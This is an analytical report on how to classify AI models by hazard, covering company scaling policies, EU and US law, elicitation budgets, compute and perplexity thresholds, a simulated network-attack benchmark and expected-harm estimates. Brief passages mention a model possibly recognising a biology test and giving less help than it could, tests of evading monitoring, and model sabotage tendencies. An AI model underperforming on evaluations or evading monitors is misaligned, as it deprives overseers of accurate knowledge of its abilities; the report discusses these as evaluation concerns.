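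Anthropic replies that no company could have met the higher levels alone. It cites a RAND report that describes the strictest of five security standards as "currently not possible". That standard is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The company could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy. It also argues that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while others continued, because the least careful developers would then set the pace.

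A defence by an Anthropic insider, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that the commitments were never as firm as many people believed. The company could always revise them, and its policy had always warned that it might if competitors didn't make similar commitments. This is a fair point about the text, but it doesn't help anyone who relied on the commitments being firm.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* takes a middle position, arguing that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. GovAI values the new risk reports, though they still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. It worries most that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything comparable.

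Anthropic's explanation of why it couldn't keep its old promise is mostly convincing, but the new promise is still weaker. The company lists an "anti-regulatory political climate" among the causes. It kept its list of thresholds and the safeguards it thinks each one calls for. A hazard classification can stay the same when a company weakens its promise about safeguards, just as a chemical stays in its hazard category when the available warehouses aren't good enough. But the pressure to choose a milder category is much greater when one company writes the categories, assigns its own products to them and pays for the safeguards.

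Anthropic has also shown that it will sometimes hold back when no fixed rule requires it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The policy doesn't list such a pause among its measures for the AI research threshold, although Anthropic promises delays in some competitive situations and reserves the right to stop at any time. Because the pause is voluntary, Anthropic can end it when it chooses. A pause in general release also doesn't by itself stop internal use, where automated research would happen.

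### What the law requires

Publishing a framework of this kind is becoming a legal duty for the largest developers. Developers of general-purpose AI can use the European Union's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign its safety chapter must write a framework and, for each serious risk, define measurable tiers based at least partly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level, so that the developer has planned for the next tier. Signatories must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

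California's SB 53 applies mainly to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and follow a framework that explains which thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. If they change the framework significantly, they have to publish the new version within 30 days and give their reasons. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's law closely, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

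None of the three sets a shared scale of classes. The EU code comes closest, because it names the risks and requires tiers, but each developer still defines the tiers itself. Under SB 53, California can penalise a company for breaking the rules in its own framework, but the company largely sets the thresholds. A developer with vague thresholds may therefore find the law easier to obey than one with precise thresholds. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, calls for further legislation, including requirements for testing and auditing and for outside evaluators who work inside the companies.

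Each company has also written a second document in response to the laws. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU code, but it still bases its decisions on its *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which does cover cyberattacks. Anthropic also works with two definitions of "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines it partly by numbers, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* uses the term for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, so a model could pose a catastrophic risk under the Californian law but not under Anthropic's own policy.

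## Can a file of weights be hazardous in itself?

AI developers disagree about thresholds, but they all assume that a model itself can be graded. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology), arguing that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

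Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is phishing. A phishing email is meant to get its reader to open a harmful link or attachment, but the text may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline, and the model that writes it has no information about what the link opens. The only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails. They think much the same about biological weapons, because most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about general laboratory work.

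Applied to classification, this reasoning suggests that hazard classes for model weights are incoherent:

1. A hazard class belongs to a thing through properties that the thing keeps wherever it goes.
2. What a model can do depends on its tools and prompts, the computing time, any further training and the user, and not on the weights alone.
3. The harm a model does depends on its release condition and on other people's defences.
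4. So no hazard class can belong to the weights.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't go this far. They want testers to find out what the newest models let attackers do, so that defenders get an early warning. A hazard class could record what the testers find. A reply called *AI safety is sometimes a model property* argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't settle whether a file of weights can have a hazard class of its own.

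### Chemical classes assume conditions too

A chemical's class also depends on conditions. Alfred University's *Annex 2 Classification and Labeling Summary Tables* puts a liquid in the most flammable category if it boils at or below 35 °C and has a flash point below 23 °C. The flash point is the lowest temperature at which the vapour will catch fire. Laboratories measure it in standard equipment and correct it to normal air pressure. The liquid catches fire at a lower temperature on a high mountain, but its category doesn't change. The United Nations ties the criteria for physical hazards such as flammability to specific test methods, but accepts any sound and validated method for health hazards.

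Some chemicals are hazardous only in combination with something else. The GHS has a chapter on *Substances and mixtures which, in contact with water, emit flammable gases* (UNECE, 2025). Sodium, for example, gives off nothing when stored under oil, and its hazard class describes what would happen if somebody added water.

The hazard classification of explosives depends even more on their surroundings. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, warns that the type of packaging often decisively affects an explosive's hazard and therefore its "division", the equivalent of a category for explosives. A distributor who repacks the goods without knowing how they were packed for classification can make the classification wrong. *United Nations Changes to Explosives Hazard Classification Benchmarks*, from the NATO munitions safety centre MSIAC, criticized the classes before a 2019 revision of the UN's test manual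 as ill-suited to explosives outside their transport packaging.

A chemical class therefore describes a *disposition*, meaning what a thing would do under stated conditions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) quotes the philosopher David Lewis's statement of the simplest theory of dispositions, which is that a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if it would respond that way when exposed to it.

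Philosophers have found several kinds of counterexample to this theory, and each has a counterpart in AI. A *mask* blocks the response, as bubble wrap does for a glass and a content filter does for a chatbot. A *fink* removes the disposition just as the stimulus arrives. A hosting company that deleted a model's weights whenever somebody made a dangerous request would be a fink. A *mimicker* produces the response when the disposition is absent. In Lewis's example, a person who hates styrofoam destroys any styrofoam cup that someone strikes, although the cup isn't fragile. A powerful tool can make a weak model look dangerous in the same way.

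So the argument's first premise is too strict, because it would also rule out many chemical hazard classes. A class can depend on conditions if the scheme states them and everyone uses the same ones. The titanium dioxide dispute was partly about which conditions the law allows.

### What it means for a model to be able to do something

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply to AI the long philosophical debate about what it means for a person to be able to do something. They identify a model with its weights and architecture, and treat everything else, including prompts, filters and tools, as *background conditions*. In their account, a model can do X if there are some background conditions in which it reliably succeeds at X whenever it "tries". It "tries" when the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed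 at doing X, though they don't claim that a model has intentions.

This condition rules out lucky successes. Suppose a user types "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The answer, 57, is correct, but the model hasn't added the numbers. A tester can show this by changing 23 to 24, because the answer will still be 57. A model that was adding would answer 58, and it would still answer 57 if the tester only reworded the original question. Testers can use the same method to catch a model that has memorised a published test.

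The account also explains why training a model to refuse dangerous requests usually leaves its abilities intact. The model tries less often, but is about as likely to succeed when it does try. Harding and Sharadin admit that perfect refusal training would be a problem for their account, because it would be odd to insist that a model still had an ability if no prompt could ever make it try. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses their definition and also distinguishes having an ability from showing it.

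The phrase "some background conditions" is the main difficulty for a hazard class. Testers can't try every prompt and tool, so they need an *elicitation budget*, which is a stated limit on the computing, staff time, tools and extra training they may use to bring out an ability.

Extra training is the most awkward item in the budget, because it changes the weights. Harding and Sharadin treat the result as a new model, but if very little training brings out an ability, they take this as indirect evidence that the original model already had it. They suggest measuring how hard an ability is to elicit by the computing required. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes more sharply between *latent* abilities, which prompts or adjustments to the model's internal activity can bring out, and *absent* ones, which the model would need training to acquire. For classification, the cost of training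 seems more useful than this distinction, because the buyer of a harmless model needs to know if $500 of training would make it dangerous.

The scheme must also specify how often the model has to succeed. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats ability as a probability of success within a computing budget, and separates tasks that a model can do reliably from those where success is practically impossible. Many dangerous tasks may fall in between. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success on each independent attempt, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). That may be enough for a hacker, who can often see at once which attempt worked, but it is much less useful to someone growing a virus, who can't run 1,000 laboratory experiments.

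Testers can vary the user's skill too. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) describes a way to test a model on the same task with nothing supplied, with the correct results of earlier steps, and with false results. An expert user often knows the correct earlier results, while a novice may supply false ones without realising it. A biological test could therefore report separate results for experts and novices.

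### How much elicitation changes the result

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much more AI models achieve with a larger computing budget. They tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. The models could submit many answers to each task, and in half of the runs they received feedback on whether each answer was right.

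| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
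| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics result comes from only 12 problems. For the two computing benchmarks, the usual budget was already large, so there was less to gain. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added about 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it wasn't. In a separate set of 71 hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even that budget was too small to measure the most they could do.

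According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found in 2024 that on some tasks, differences in elicitation affected results much more than differences between model versions did. A more capable model could therefore be put in a lower hazard class than a weaker one if the laboratory testing it put less effort into elicitation.

This evidence confirms that a model's behavior depends heavily on more than its weights, but it doesn't show that the weights have no hazard class. If the same tester gives two models of the same architecture the same tools and budget, and one succeeds far more often, the difference must come from the weights. But identical conditions aren't always fair. Harding and Sharadin point out that a prompt that suits one model may hold another back, so testers should look for the best prompt for each. A classification scheme should set the testers' budget and let them choose how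 to use it.

In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting how a model's ability varies with the computing budget, instead of giving a single score. The results would then show what almost anyone could do with a small budget and what a well-funded group could do with a large one.

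### Leaving exposure to the handling rules

Harm depends on release and defences, but these factors affect risk rather than hazard. A scheme can address them in its handling requirements without changing the hazard class.

Some safety engineers may find it unnatural to call a file of weights hazardous in itself. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, explain that their field traditionally assesses a system for the setting where people will use it. Engineers assess a self-driving car, for example, for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. The paper calls this "downstream" safety and contrasts it with "upstream" work on dangers that go beyond any one application. A hospital can make a downstream assessment of a model it plans to install, but the developer who posted the weights can't, because it doesn't know the hospital plans to use them. An upstream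 class may therefore be the best the developer can offer.

Refusal training is harder to place because it is a defence that consists of changes to the weights. Further training can undo it, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that even well-meaning users sometimes weaken it by accident. Testers should therefore remove the refusals as part of elicitation and classify the abilities that remain.

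That advice suits misuse better than sabotage by the model itself, where the model's tendency to attempt sabotage is part of the danger. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) finds that measuring both tendencies and abilities predicts an AI system's performance better than measuring abilities alone. A scheme should record both what sabotage the model could carry out and how readily it does so in ordinary use.

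### Hard cases

A set of weights on a disconnected drive and an identical set on a public website belong in the same hazard class, but the handling rules should treat them very differently. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2024) distinguishes a system's *absolute capabilities*, which it could show given any resources, from its *contextual capabilities*, which it can show in its present situation. A model in cold storage can't hold a conversation, but it has the same absolute capabilities as a running copy.

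Encryption seems to undermine this reasoning, but the practical answer is to classify the weights inside and treat encryption as a handling measure, like the packaging around an explosive substance, because a label is meant to warn people who may later obtain the key. Without the key, the file is useless at any realistic elicitation budget. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try every 128-bit key. On a strict reading, the encrypted file is therefore harmless by itself, and only the file and the 16-byte key together have the model's full hazard.

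One way to split a model's weights between two companies is to give the first a file of random numbers and the second the weights scrambled with those numbers. Each file alone is noise, but together they give back the whole model. The chemical mixture formula can't describe this, because two parts with no hazard combine into something very hazardous. The scheme should classify the pair and set rules for keeping the parts separate.

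If the companies instead cut the model in half, with the early stages of the arithmetic in one file and the later stages in the other, each file contains trained weights. Someone might be able to train a replacement for the missing half for less than the original cost. Whether half a model should get the full model's class then depends on whether training the replacement fits within the elicitation budget.

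When a modest model has a powerful tool, the problem is mostly deciding which abilities to attribute to the model and which to the tool. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* gives the example of a model that can't add six-digit numbers but can find a calculator online. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) distinguishes tools that extend an ability from those that only inflate a score. In its hypothetical example, a model recalls 80% of some facts while they are in the text in front of it but only 20% a day later without that text, so the high score reflected access to the text rather than the model's memory.

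A tester can swap the parts of a system to find out which one matters. Suppose a model uses a program that designs proteins. If a much weaker model gets almost the same results with the program, the program should get the high hazard class. If the results are much worse, the original model was contributing something important. Either way, the combination should have its own class, because somebody may use it as a single system. Ordinary tools, such as web search and a place to run code, can be part of the standard test conditions, since nearly every attacker has them.

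A training recipe is the code, data and settings someone would need to recreate a model, without the weights themselves. Training the 70-billion-weight model described earlier takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that is roughly 4.4 million chip-hours, or nearly $9 million at $2 an hour. The recipe could therefore replace the weights for someone with $10 million, but not for someone with $100,000. A recipe for retraining a published model might cost only a few hundred dollars to follow, and would then be almost as hazardous as the finished derived model. Recipes are also ideas that people can discuss and rediscover, so they probably need separate rules. Export law already has a separate category for them, called "technology".

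### A profile by domain

Despite these objections, a scheme can assign weights a hazard class, but only for a particular domain and at a stated elicitation budget. For weights W, domain d and budget b, let P(W, d, b) be the best result that competent testers can get without exceeding the budget. The scheme sets cut-offs for P that determine the class. A larger budget can raise P but can't lower it, because the testers don't have to spend it all.

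A hypothetical model might be in Class 2 for cyberattacks at $1,000 and Class 3 at $100,000, but in Class 1 for chemical weapons at both amounts. Together these classes form a profile, like the separate classifications that the GHS gives petrol, and averaging them would hide the most useful information. Someone storing the file might reasonably look only at the highest class, because a thief would get every ability at once, but a chemistry department that wants to use the model needs the whole profile.

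The entries also need to be separate because some domains are much better suited to classification than others. Testers can measure a model's hacking ability by counting how many of a set of computer systems it can break into. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of phishing is much harder to classify, because writing harmful emails takes the same skill as writing any other email. A class for persuasive writing might be coherent but too broad to be useful.

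### Where the comparison with chemicals fails

A chemist can test a solvent for a limited list of hazards and be fairly confident that it has no others, but no such list exists for a general-purpose model. Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1* warns that it may never be possible to determine everything an advanced AI system can do. It notes that the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, has said it will not designate any system as "safe". A blank in a model's profile must therefore mean "not tested", and buyers may easily misread it as "not dangerous".

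The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes a way to regulate despite this ignorance. Regulators would put more emphasis on the companies that develop the most advanced AI, use characteristics such as total research spending to decide which companies to cover, and then focus largely on those companies' procedures. This could work well for a large laboratory with surprising new models, but it would do much less for a hospital that downloads weights from a hobbyist.

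Users of a popular model can also find ways to make it more dangerous, whereas people who buy acetone rarely discover how to make it more flammable. Model users constantly share new prompts, tools and add-ons, and together they can easily outspend the testers. If 100,000 hobbyists each spend $20 experimenting with a model, they spend $2 million in total, and any dangerous trick one of them finds can reach the others the same day. A class based on a $100,000 test could therefore badly underestimate what the public will achieve, even if the test was sound.

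Finally, the reference conditions keep changing. Old and new flash points are comparable because normal air pressure stays the same, but $100,000 buys more computing than it used to, and testers have better tools. In the experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may understate each new generation by more than the last. The targets change as well, since software companies may fix the flaws that a model can exploit today, whereas human skin will be just as vulnerable to acid next year. If a scheme keeps its 2026 tools and targets, its classes will stay comparable but will gradually stop describing real attacks. Updating the tools and targets can change a model's class even if its file stays the same.

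## What should decide a model's class?

A profile with a separate class for each danger needs good measurements, and the best ones take weeks of expert work. Developers have posted far too many models for anyone to test them all that carefully, so regulators have looked for criteria that are easier to apply, starting with the amount of computation used in training.

### Training compute

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶, as the abandoned export-control entry did. At the chip speed and price assumed earlier, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million and 10²⁶ about $140 million, so most universities and start-ups fall below both thresholds.

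Compute appealed to lawmakers because it was easy to calculate in advance and because larger training runs had reliably produced better models. Lawmakers set the thresholds near or above the largest runs of the time so that the rules would cover only the most advanced models.

The link between compute and ability has since weakened. The two main stages of training a large model are *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict text, and *reinforcement learning*, in which it attempts tasks such as maths problems and its weights are adjusted to make success more likely. OpenAI used about ten times more pretraining compute for GPT-4.5 than for earlier models but quietly retired it, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Much of the progress came instead from models such as o1 and o3, which OpenAI made by adding a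 lot of reinforcement learning to a pretrained model.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method places models and benchmarks on one scale of ability and difficulty, so two models can get comparable scores from different sets of tests. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose 90% faster from April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning.

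In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. They included some that had advanced what AI could do, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the totals include reinforcement learning. A reply there adds that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

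A rule with a 10²⁶ threshold can therefore miss some very capable models. McCandlish said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had already escaped regulation because the rules relied on that threshold alone.

Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. This would help, but perhaps not for long. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. Lowering the threshold tenfold would therefore offset only about two years of such progress.

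Compute is an even worse guide to derived models. Compressing a model or merging two takes almost no training, yet the result keeps most of the original's abilities. A regulator could add the original's compute to the total, but leading developers usually keep that figure secret for competitive reasons.

### Perplexity

*Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text. Before each token, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose the three tokens that actually come next had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplied together, these make 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for a perplexity of about 2.5. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formula is:

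perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Researchers usually quote the number inside the outer brackets, called the *loss*, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.92 for the second. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a computer can store likely tokens in fewer bits. The first model needs six bits for the three tokens and the second needs four.

The measurement is very cheap. Running 10 million tokens of text through a 70-billion-weight model takes about an hour on one chip.

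*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's own loss figures and proposes perplexity as a metric that all developers could share. He argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from training better compressors, and that other methods mostly harness it. Under his proposal, developers would agree on limits, set by perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

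OpenAI's leaders took up the idea eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*. The essay's two principles, quoted in Downes (2026), are that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Downes thinks "evolving limits" is a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh, since even a temporary limit could delay a dangerous model.

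Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute. More efficient pretraining gives a lower perplexity for the same number of operations, so a perplexity limit would catch improvements that a compute limit would miss. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The most important is that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures Kaplan used, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

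| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to show the least a model can do, but not the most.

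Perplexity can be a poor guide to capability for years. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A classification by perplexity would have put those two models in the same class, although GPT-5.2 could do far more. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so perplexity may be more informative now.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores did (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If that held for all models, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to closed models, and companies might also work harder on reinforcement learning under a cap.

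Kaplan's other two objections concern how companies would respond. A developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. A cap on pretraining would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to give models goals that people don't want. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

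Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an example of how to cheat a cap based on perplexity. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite if the test contains a Z, however capable the model is. An auditor would spot this but might miss a subtler version. Larsen and colleagues still think a cap would be better than nothing, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance. They would prefer one that also stopped companies from saving up better algorithms to use once the cap was lifted.

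Comparing losses across companies is also difficult, because each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units. Companies also split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each need 200 bits to store a paragraph. If one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 80, the first has a perplexity of 4 and the second about 5.7, although they predict the paragraph equally well. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily create a shared test set, and measuring bits per character instead of per token would remove the distortion from tokenization.

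A hazard class based on perplexity could also miss dangerous knowledge, because perplexity on general text is one number for all subjects. A model trained on no virology may predict novels, news and computer code as well as one trained on a great deal of it, and the two would have almost the same perplexity. This matters less for OpenAI's proposal, which is meant to slow down the most advanced models as a group, than it would for a label on a file.

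Kaplan would rather combine several measurements: a general capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check these measurements.

### A simulated break-in

The most direct way to test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack is to give it a network to attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared minimum threshold for cyber ability based on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Under this threshold, a model that completes all 32 steps should get stronger safeguards, whichever company made it.

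They rejected several other tests. The best models already score about 93% on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, so it can hardly distinguish between them. One version of another test runs only on OpenAI's internal setup, so outsiders can't repeat it. Models still had room to improve on the network attack, and the UK's AI Security Institute had used it to test several generations of models.

| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
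|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview got equally far through the attacks on average, but Mythos Preview finished three times as often. A scheme that graded models by average steps would put them in the same class, while one that counted complete attacks might separate them. Complete attacks are a closer measure of danger, because an attack that stops partway doesn't achieve its goal.

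GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten runs, which suggests a success rate of 20%, but ten runs are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 56%, and any rate in that range could reasonably have produced the result. The interval for Mythos Preview is about 26% to 88%, which overlaps with it. If the two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in six.

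Anterola and colleagues don't want one noisy run to decide a model's status, so a model crosses their threshold only when the lower end of the interval is above zero. But with the type of interval they use, a single success always puts the lower end above zero (about 0.0025 for one success in ten). Their rule is therefore the same as "at least one complete attack", and one run can still decide a model's status. This may not be a serious problem in practice, since a weak model is unlikely to get through 32 steps by luck.

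The opposite mistake, missing an ability the model has, should worry me more than it does, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all ten runs.

Such a model would stay in the lower class, although a patient criminal could keep trying. The paper's table lists the models with no successes as having success rates below 5%, but ten failures are compatible with a rate as high as 31%. Testers need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from a model that succeeds one time in ten.

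They also need to fix the token budget, which Anterola and colleagues set at 100 million tokens per run. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that never finishes with 100 million tokens might therefore finish with more, and a developer free to set the budget could choose one at which its model failed. GPT-4o had only 10 million tokens, so its result isn't strictly comparable with the others. They must also keep the software that connects the model to the network the same.

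Ten runs at the full budget use a billion tokens. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, ten runs would cost $5,000 and 29 runs would cost $14,500, plus the work of building the network. A company that spends $100 million on training could easily afford this, but it is far too much for a hobbyist who posts a new copy every week.

Completing the simulated attack is the lowest of several proposed thresholds. Higher ones would cover finding new vulnerabilities without human help and breaking into well-defended systems from start to finish. Anterola and colleagues want to measure vulnerability discovery separately from complete attacks because the two abilities improve at different rates. One group of AI agents has already found 203 confirmed zero-day vulnerabilities in open-source software. Its ability to find vulnerabilities is well beyond the lowest threshold, but this doesn't show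 that the agents could break into a well-defended system such as a bank's.

The higher thresholds matter more now. The two models that completed the attack came out in April, and by August OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level for cyber. The lowest threshold probably no longer separates the leading models. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* describes the general problem that a test every model passes can't rule out danger. Anthropic had already run into this problem in biology. One possible replacement is to measure models on problems nobody has solved yet.

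A simulated network also differs from a real one. For example, every model starts with the same access to the network, while a criminal would first have to trick an employee or find a weakness to get in. The test is therefore better at ranking models than at predicting how many companies they could break into.

### Expected harm

Anterola and colleagues also try to estimate the damage itself. For each type of attack, they multiply three numbers:

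expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They then subtract the harm that would happen without AI. Suppose scammers make a million attempts a year, 1% of them succeed, and each success costs the victim $10,000. The expected harm is $100 million. If AI raises the attempts to 1.3 million and the success rate to 1.2%, the expected harm becomes $156 million, so AI adds $56 million.

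The last step is to multiply the added harm by an *exposure factor* for the release condition. A public API has a factor of 1. Access limited to vetted users should have a lower factor, because fewer criminals can use the model. Open weights can have a factor above 1, because anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards.

Without AI, cybercrime is estimated to cost the world about $500 billion a year. A model as capable as Mythos Preview, available to everyone through a public API, would add about $67.9 billion a year. Of this, $49.65 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing and fraudulent business emails, and $18.25 billion from more skilled attackers.

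The paper compares these figures with SB 53's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic damage. To keep the added harm below that threshold, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% (1 / 67.9) of its level under public access. A $500 million limit would require a cut to about 0.74%. These percentages refer to misuse rather than the share of customers admitted, so a company could admit half of its customers and still meet the target if it kept out nearly all the criminals.

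These results depend heavily on the paper's own estimates, as the paper acknowledges. The $500 billion estimate for cybercrime could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The figures for individual types of crime were chosen to match the total, and the paper cites no evidence for the exposure factors. With the low estimate of cybercrime, the added harm falls to about $13.6 billion and the exposure target rises to 7.4%. With the high estimate, the target is 0.74%. The comparison with SB 53 is also loose, because the statute refers to damage from a single incident, while the model adds up a year of mostly small crimes.

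The calculation also leaves out any help that AI gives defenders, who may well benefit most against common crimes such as phishing. But even if that help cancelled out all the added harm from common crimes, skilled attackers would still add $18.25 billion in harm. Anterola and colleagues are therefore more confident that the harm from public access exceeds $1 billion than they are in any particular figure. This conclusion held under the changes they tried, though their estimate of how much AI helps skilled attackers is also a guess.

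The method gave no usable threshold for biological weapons. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that researchers have no record from which to estimate how many people will try, how often they will succeed or how many victims there will be. Researchers can correct their estimates for cybercrime against real losses because it happens every day.

Biology also has no test equivalent to the simulated network. An attacker would have to complete several stages, including planning, getting materials and laboratory work, but most tests cover only the stages that depend on information. Models already do extremely well on these tests. If a planner without AI had a 50% chance of completing the planning stage, perfect planning advice could at most double the overall chance of success. The practical stages would still be difficult, although laboratory automation and biological design tools are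 making some of them easier.

Anthropic has run trials that cover more of the process, but they are small and hard to repeat. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and those with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high, just short of Anthropic's warning level of 2. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues note that these differences could be noise, or that the newer model may have recognised the test and given less help than it could.

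For automated AI research, they propose a threshold based on speed instead of expected harm: a model crosses it by making AI progress at least five times faster than its usual trend for at least three months. This might work as an alarm for a whole company, but it's a poor criterion for classifying a file, because a model could cross it only after months of use.

Expected harm also has a more basic drawback as a criterion for hazard classes, because it measures risk rather than hazard. Even if a regulator used an exposure factor of 1 for every model, the result would change whenever the number of criminals rose or companies improved their defences.

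### Tiers based on risk

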